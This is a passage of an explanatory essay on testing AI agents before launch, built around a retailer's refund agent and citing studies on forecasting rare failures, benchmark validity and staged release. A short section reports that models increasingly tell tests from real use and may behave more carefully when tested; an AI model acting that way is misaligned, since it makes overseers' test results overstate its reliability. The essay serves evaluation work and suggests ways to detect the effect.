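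Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 old requests. The worst one goes wrong in 1% of runs (10⁻²), and the tenth worst in 0.01% (10⁻⁴). The exponent halves, from −4 to −2, when requests become ten times as rare. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent halves again each time requests become another ten times as rare.

| Requests handled | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
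| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 32% |

In five days of full production, the retailer should expect to receive a request that the agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting wrong, although no request in the test was nearly that risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, mostly with queries designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 and deployments from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

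A factor of ten is a wide margin for a retailer, because a forecast of two severe errors a month could mean one every five months or 20 a month. The line is based on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can change its slope. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones, so it can't correct for a pilot that left out gift cards.

The amount of computing required may be a bigger obstacle for agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers could calculate a query's probability directly from the model, because they had defined the bad behaviour as a particular text or keyword. An agent can arrive at a wrong refund in many ways over ten steps, so the retailer would have to run each request many times and count the wrong refunds. Detecting a probability of 0.01% takes around 10,000 runs of one request, or 10 million for 1,000 requests. The method reduces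 the number of different cases a company needs, but not necessarily the amount of computing.

A smaller test may still be worthwhile. If the retailer runs each of its 1,000 old requests 30 times, any particular request that fails one time in ten has a 96% chance of failing at least once. The retailer can then look at what the failed requests have in common and send similar ones to a clerk.

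## Which tests before launch could predict how an agent will do in production?

An agent that passes its tests may still do badly once customers depend on it. Psychologists face the same problem with exams for job applicants. A test's predictive validity is how closely its results match later performance, and psychologists measure it by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance. For agents, the equivalent evidence would be a list of deployments, each with a test score from before launch and an error rate from afterwards.

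Here is what such a list might look like, with invented figures for two tests.

| Agent | Errors on test P | Errors on test Q | Errors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Bank's | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Insurer's | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Airline's | 4% | 5% | 8% |

Test Q gets the average right, at 5%, but it rates the insurer's agent as the best of the four when that agent is the second worst. Test P finds only half of the errors but ranks the agents correctly, so a company could double the test's result to get a good forecast. A company would need the last column to tell which test to use.

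No company or researcher seems to have published a list of real agents that gives both their test scores before launch and their results in production. Companies publish benchmark scores, or counts of the cases their agents have handled, but rarely both for the same agent. Many have no score to publish. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set.

A small number of deployments wouldn't show much about how well a test predicts performance in production. If 30 deployments showed a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and later performance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 (nearly useless for prediction) to 0.73 (very good).

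Companies also launch only the agents that did well in tests, so they never find out how the rejected ones would have done. Suppose a test's scores correlate at 0.6 with later performance across all agents. If companies launch only the better-scoring half, the correlation among launched agents falls to about 0.4, and the test looks less predictive than it is. Companies can avoid this problem with shadow running, which means running an agent on live cases without letting its output take effect, then comparing that output with what people did. A retailer could test a rejected agent this way without sending anybody a wrong refund.

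### Would anybody accept the work?

Without data on launches, the next best evidence is whether a test agrees with the people who would have to accept the agent's work.

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The agent writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of those projects without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when the tests did.

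To measure that inconsistency, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap grows to 35 points. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. The true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put that model's adjusted score anywhere from 63% to 42%.

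Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standards into the test. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed the first version, in *Introducing FrontierCode*, to test whether a maintainer would merge the change. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent has to work out some of the requirements for itself. For example, if the instructions mention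 a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch in October, with 45.5%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November. The score is a weighted total of points, and a solution that fails any "blocking" requirement gets zero, so the score is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. For example, an agent that avoided a zero on 60% of the tasks and earned 82% of the points on those would score about 49%.

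FrontierCode 2.0's stricter requirements and larger tasks widened the gaps between models and changed their ranking. The eight models that Cognition lists were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but are spread over 28 points on version 2.0, where SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. A company that relied on the older scores might have thought it hardly mattered which model it bought. Cognition considers the new version closer to what users experience, which is plausible, but nobody has checked either version against error rates at companies that use these models.

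The Remote Labor Index comes closer to how a paying customer would judge an agent's work. It uses 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, asks evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

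The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 therefore did about 39 of the 240 projects well enough. Stronger models have come out since.

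Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That is much higher than the figure for METR's maintainers, but evaluators can easily agree when nearly every project fails. If they had rejected every project without looking at it, they would have agreed 100% of the time and, when the benchmark launched, been wrong about only 2.5% of the best agent's projects.

Two tests also aren't equivalent just because both use human judges. On GDPval, graders rated GPT-5's work as good as a human expert's or better 39% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI work with a professional's, so most of the gap presumably comes from the tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained,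 so even a high score wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job. The retailer's agent gets less well-defined tasks, because customers don't write a brief and some change their minds partway through an exchange.

### Why 46% predicts neither 79% nor 25%

OpenAI published the other half of the missing evidence, results from real use, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It looked at tasks that its own researchers had given to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

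The results varied far more by kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A team that relied on the 46% figure would underestimate how often agents succeed at monitoring and overestimate how often they succeed at writing that code.

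An average success rate also changes when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a company gives agents only these two kinds of task, and 39% of the tasks are monitoring. Its overall success rate is then 46%. If its staff notice what agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to 80%, the overall rate rises to 68%, although the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from better choices about what to hand over.

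An agent can complete a task without help and still not do it well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers at OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They evidently value the agents anyway. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months.

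GPT-6 Astra's 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0 did not successfully predict OpenAI's 46%. The figures happen to be close, but one is a total of points and the other is a share of finished tasks, and neither is near 79% or 25%. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should describe a model by a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. For the retailer, this would mean separate error rates for unopened items, broken goods, gift cards and lost parcels.

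### A test sequence for the refund agent

The retailer can get such a profile from its own records and then move step by step towards real use. The costs below use the cost model's invented figures, in which a run of the agent costs as much as a minute of clerk time and a clerk takes 12 minutes to decide a refund by hand. They also assume that the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and clerks get 1% wrong.

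| Step | Failure it reveals | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1,000 past requests, half of them unusual | Kinds of request the agent can't handle | 200 clerk hours to settle the right answers, 17 hours' worth of runs | Kinds of request that are too new to be in the records |
| Run each four more times | Decisions that change from run to run | 67 hours' worth of runs | Errors that appear only once in hundreds of runs |
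| Reword the requests and break the tools | Reliance on tidy wording; double payments after a lost reply | 33 hours' worth of runs for two versions, and an engineer to build a fake payment service | Faults nobody thought of |
| Replay recorded runs with a new version | The point at which the new version departs from the old one | 17 hours' worth of runs | Whatever would have happened after that point |
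| Shadow 400 live requests a day for four weeks | Out-of-date data, slow systems, a changed mix of requests | 187 hours' worth of runs, about 67 clerk hours on disagreements | Customers' reactions; errors in making the payment |
| Release in stages, starting with 200 a day for 30 days | Customers' reactions, fraud, failed payments | About 60 more wrong refunds than clerks would have made | Disasters rarer than about one in 2,000 |
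| Retest at every model change | Requests the old version handled and the new one doesn't | 83 hours' worth of runs, no new answers needed | Changes in customers since the sample |

Suppose gift cards, split payments and other unusual requests make up 5% of the total. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 of them, so the retailer picks 500 unusual requests and 500 ordinary ones. The agent gets 100 of the unusual ones wrong (20%) and five of the ordinary ones (1%). Its error rate on the test is 10.5%, which looks terrible, but the retailer has to weight the two groups by how common they are:

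expected error rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

In the cost model, dropping the human check saved money only if the error rate was below about 1.3%. The agent's overall error rate is too high, but it might be able to handle ordinary requests unchecked if clerks keep the unusual ones. Five errors in 500 are too few to be sure. A random sample would have given a similar average error rate but much less information about which requests to keep away from the agent.

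Replay means giving the agent the recorded messages and search results from an earlier run, so that two versions face the same circumstances. It works until the new version does something different. If the old agent asked the customer with the leaking kettle for her order number and the new one asks for a photograph, the log has no photograph to supply. The agent also needs to search the records as they were on the day of the original run. If it searches today's database, it will find that the retailer refunded the kettle last spring, and it will either copy that decision or refuse to pay twice.

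Shadow running removes both problems for requests that the agent can decide from the information a clerk has. It would also have exposed the order search that returned last week's data, because the clerks' answers would have kept differing from the agent's. But it can't test the eighth step, because the agent only proposes the payment, so it won't reveal a scaffold that pays twice when a reply gets lost.

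Staged release means widening an agent's volume or freedom in steps, each conditional on the results so far. The retailer learns more from it by assigning requests at random to the agent or the clerks. If staff choose which requests go to the agent, they will probably choose easy ones, and the agent will beat the clerks just because its requests were easier. The Swedish mammography trial assigned women at random, which makes its comparison much stronger than most of the evidence about agents. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which results would stop the release, because after a month of preparation everybody will want to continue.

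Researchers have evaluated parts of this sequence. Rabanser and colleagues found that repeated runs, rewording and broken tools expose differences that a single score hides. In Li's experiments, lost and delayed replies caused duplicate actions that ordinary tests would have missed. But these studies stop before launch, so they can't show whether companies that use such tests have fewer errors afterwards. There is even less evidence on shadow running and staged release of agents, apart from pilots still in progress, such as Utah's.

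The case for retesting is stronger. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and it reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that the models it re-evaluated did significantly better. If changes around a model can raise its score, other changes can presumably lower it. The retailer should therefore rerun its cases after changing the scaffold, not just after changing the model.

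### Why a passed test can still mislead

Past cases record what people did, which may not have been right. FrontierCode started from changes that real projects had adopted, but the reference solution now differs from the original change in 80% of its tasks. One of the original changes contained a security hole. The maintainers in METR's study wouldn't have accepted a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged.

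If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and clerks get 1% wrong, always on different requests, the two will disagree on 3%. A retailer that treats every disagreement as the agent's error will put the agent's error rate at 3% instead of 2%. And if the agent and the clerks both follow an outdated policy, they will agree and nobody will notice the errors. The retailer needs an experienced clerk to settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent, and to check some of the cases where they agree.

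People also change their behaviour once an agent answers. OpenAI's researchers seem to have learned what to delegate, which helps the agents. Taco Bell's customers learned that they could order 18,000 cups of water. The retailer's customers might discover that the words "arrived broken" bring an instant refund of up to $50, and tell their friends. Testing on old requests or in shadow mode could not reveal these changes, because those customers were dealing with clerks.

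Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A refund test can be as easy to recognise as GAIA was from its file paths, for example if the customer is called Test User, the order number is 12345, and the payment service is never busy.

If an agent is more careful in tests than in production, its test scores will be too high. The retailer can check for this by running the same requests in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, numbers and delays. If the agent makes more mistakes in the realistic version, its earlier scores were too high. If there is no difference, the result is less conclusive, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. Shadow running is harder to recognise because the requests are real, though a payment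 tool that never pays could still reveal the test.

Once a test is published, developers can optimize for it. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress among the best models, partly because models had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions (contamination).

The same thing can happen with a private test inside one company. Suppose the builders write 20 versions of the agent's instructions, try each on the same 200 requests and keep the best. All 20 have a true error rate of 2%, so each makes four errors on average. If the versions make their errors on different requests, there is an 85% chance that at least one makes no more than one error. Its measured error rate will be at most 0.5%, but its expected rate after launch will be 2%. To avoid this, the retailer can keep a few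 hundred cases hidden from the builders, run them only on the version it intends to launch, and replace them once the builders have seen the results.

### Live use or better tests?

Live use settles some questions that no test can, such as whether customers call back or whether fraudsters target the agent. Given the problems with testing before launch, a manager might decide that only live use is informative and go straight to a cautious launch.

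Live use reveals rare problems slowly. If one request in 1,000 involves an order that two people paid for, an agent handling 200 requests a day will receive one every five days on average, and 300 will take more than four years. The builders could write 300 such test cases in a week. They could also make the payment service fail 300 times in testing, which the retailer would never do with real money.

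Some common errors are also hard to detect in live use. Customers complain when a refund is too small, but most won't report one that is too large. If the retailer judges its agent by complaints, an agent that overpays will look better than one that gets every refund right, at least until the overpayments show up in the accounts. To catch these errors, the retailer has to have clerks check a random sample of refunds, which again requires deciding the correct refund in each case, just as a test before launch does.

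Even with better tests, a gradual launch is still necessary. FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index improve on automatic tests because they measure more of what makes people accept or reject work, but they still use a fixed set of tasks and no live customers. A retailer could test an agent on an excellent copy of its refund department and find after launch that the French branch words its policy differently.

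In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes, for 27 different problems, that had failed the automatic tests. They found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. Failing the tests was therefore strong evidence against a fix, though passing them was only weak evidence in its favour. The sample is small and consists entirely of code, and a refund test with a carelessly written answer key would also reject good agents. Still, tests before launch seem much better at ruling agents out than at approving them. Ruling out an agent is also cheapest before launch, so the retailer should drop an agent that fails the tests and give one that passes more freedom in stages, as it performs well.

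This would also produce some of the missing data on predictive validity. Each time the retailer changes models, it can record the retest score next to the error rate clerks find over the following month. One retailer will collect only a few pairs a year, but a vendor with 100 customers could collect enough in a single upgrade to show which of its tests predict errors in production. The vendor would have an incentive to publish only flattering results, so customers may have to ask for the results before they sign the contract.
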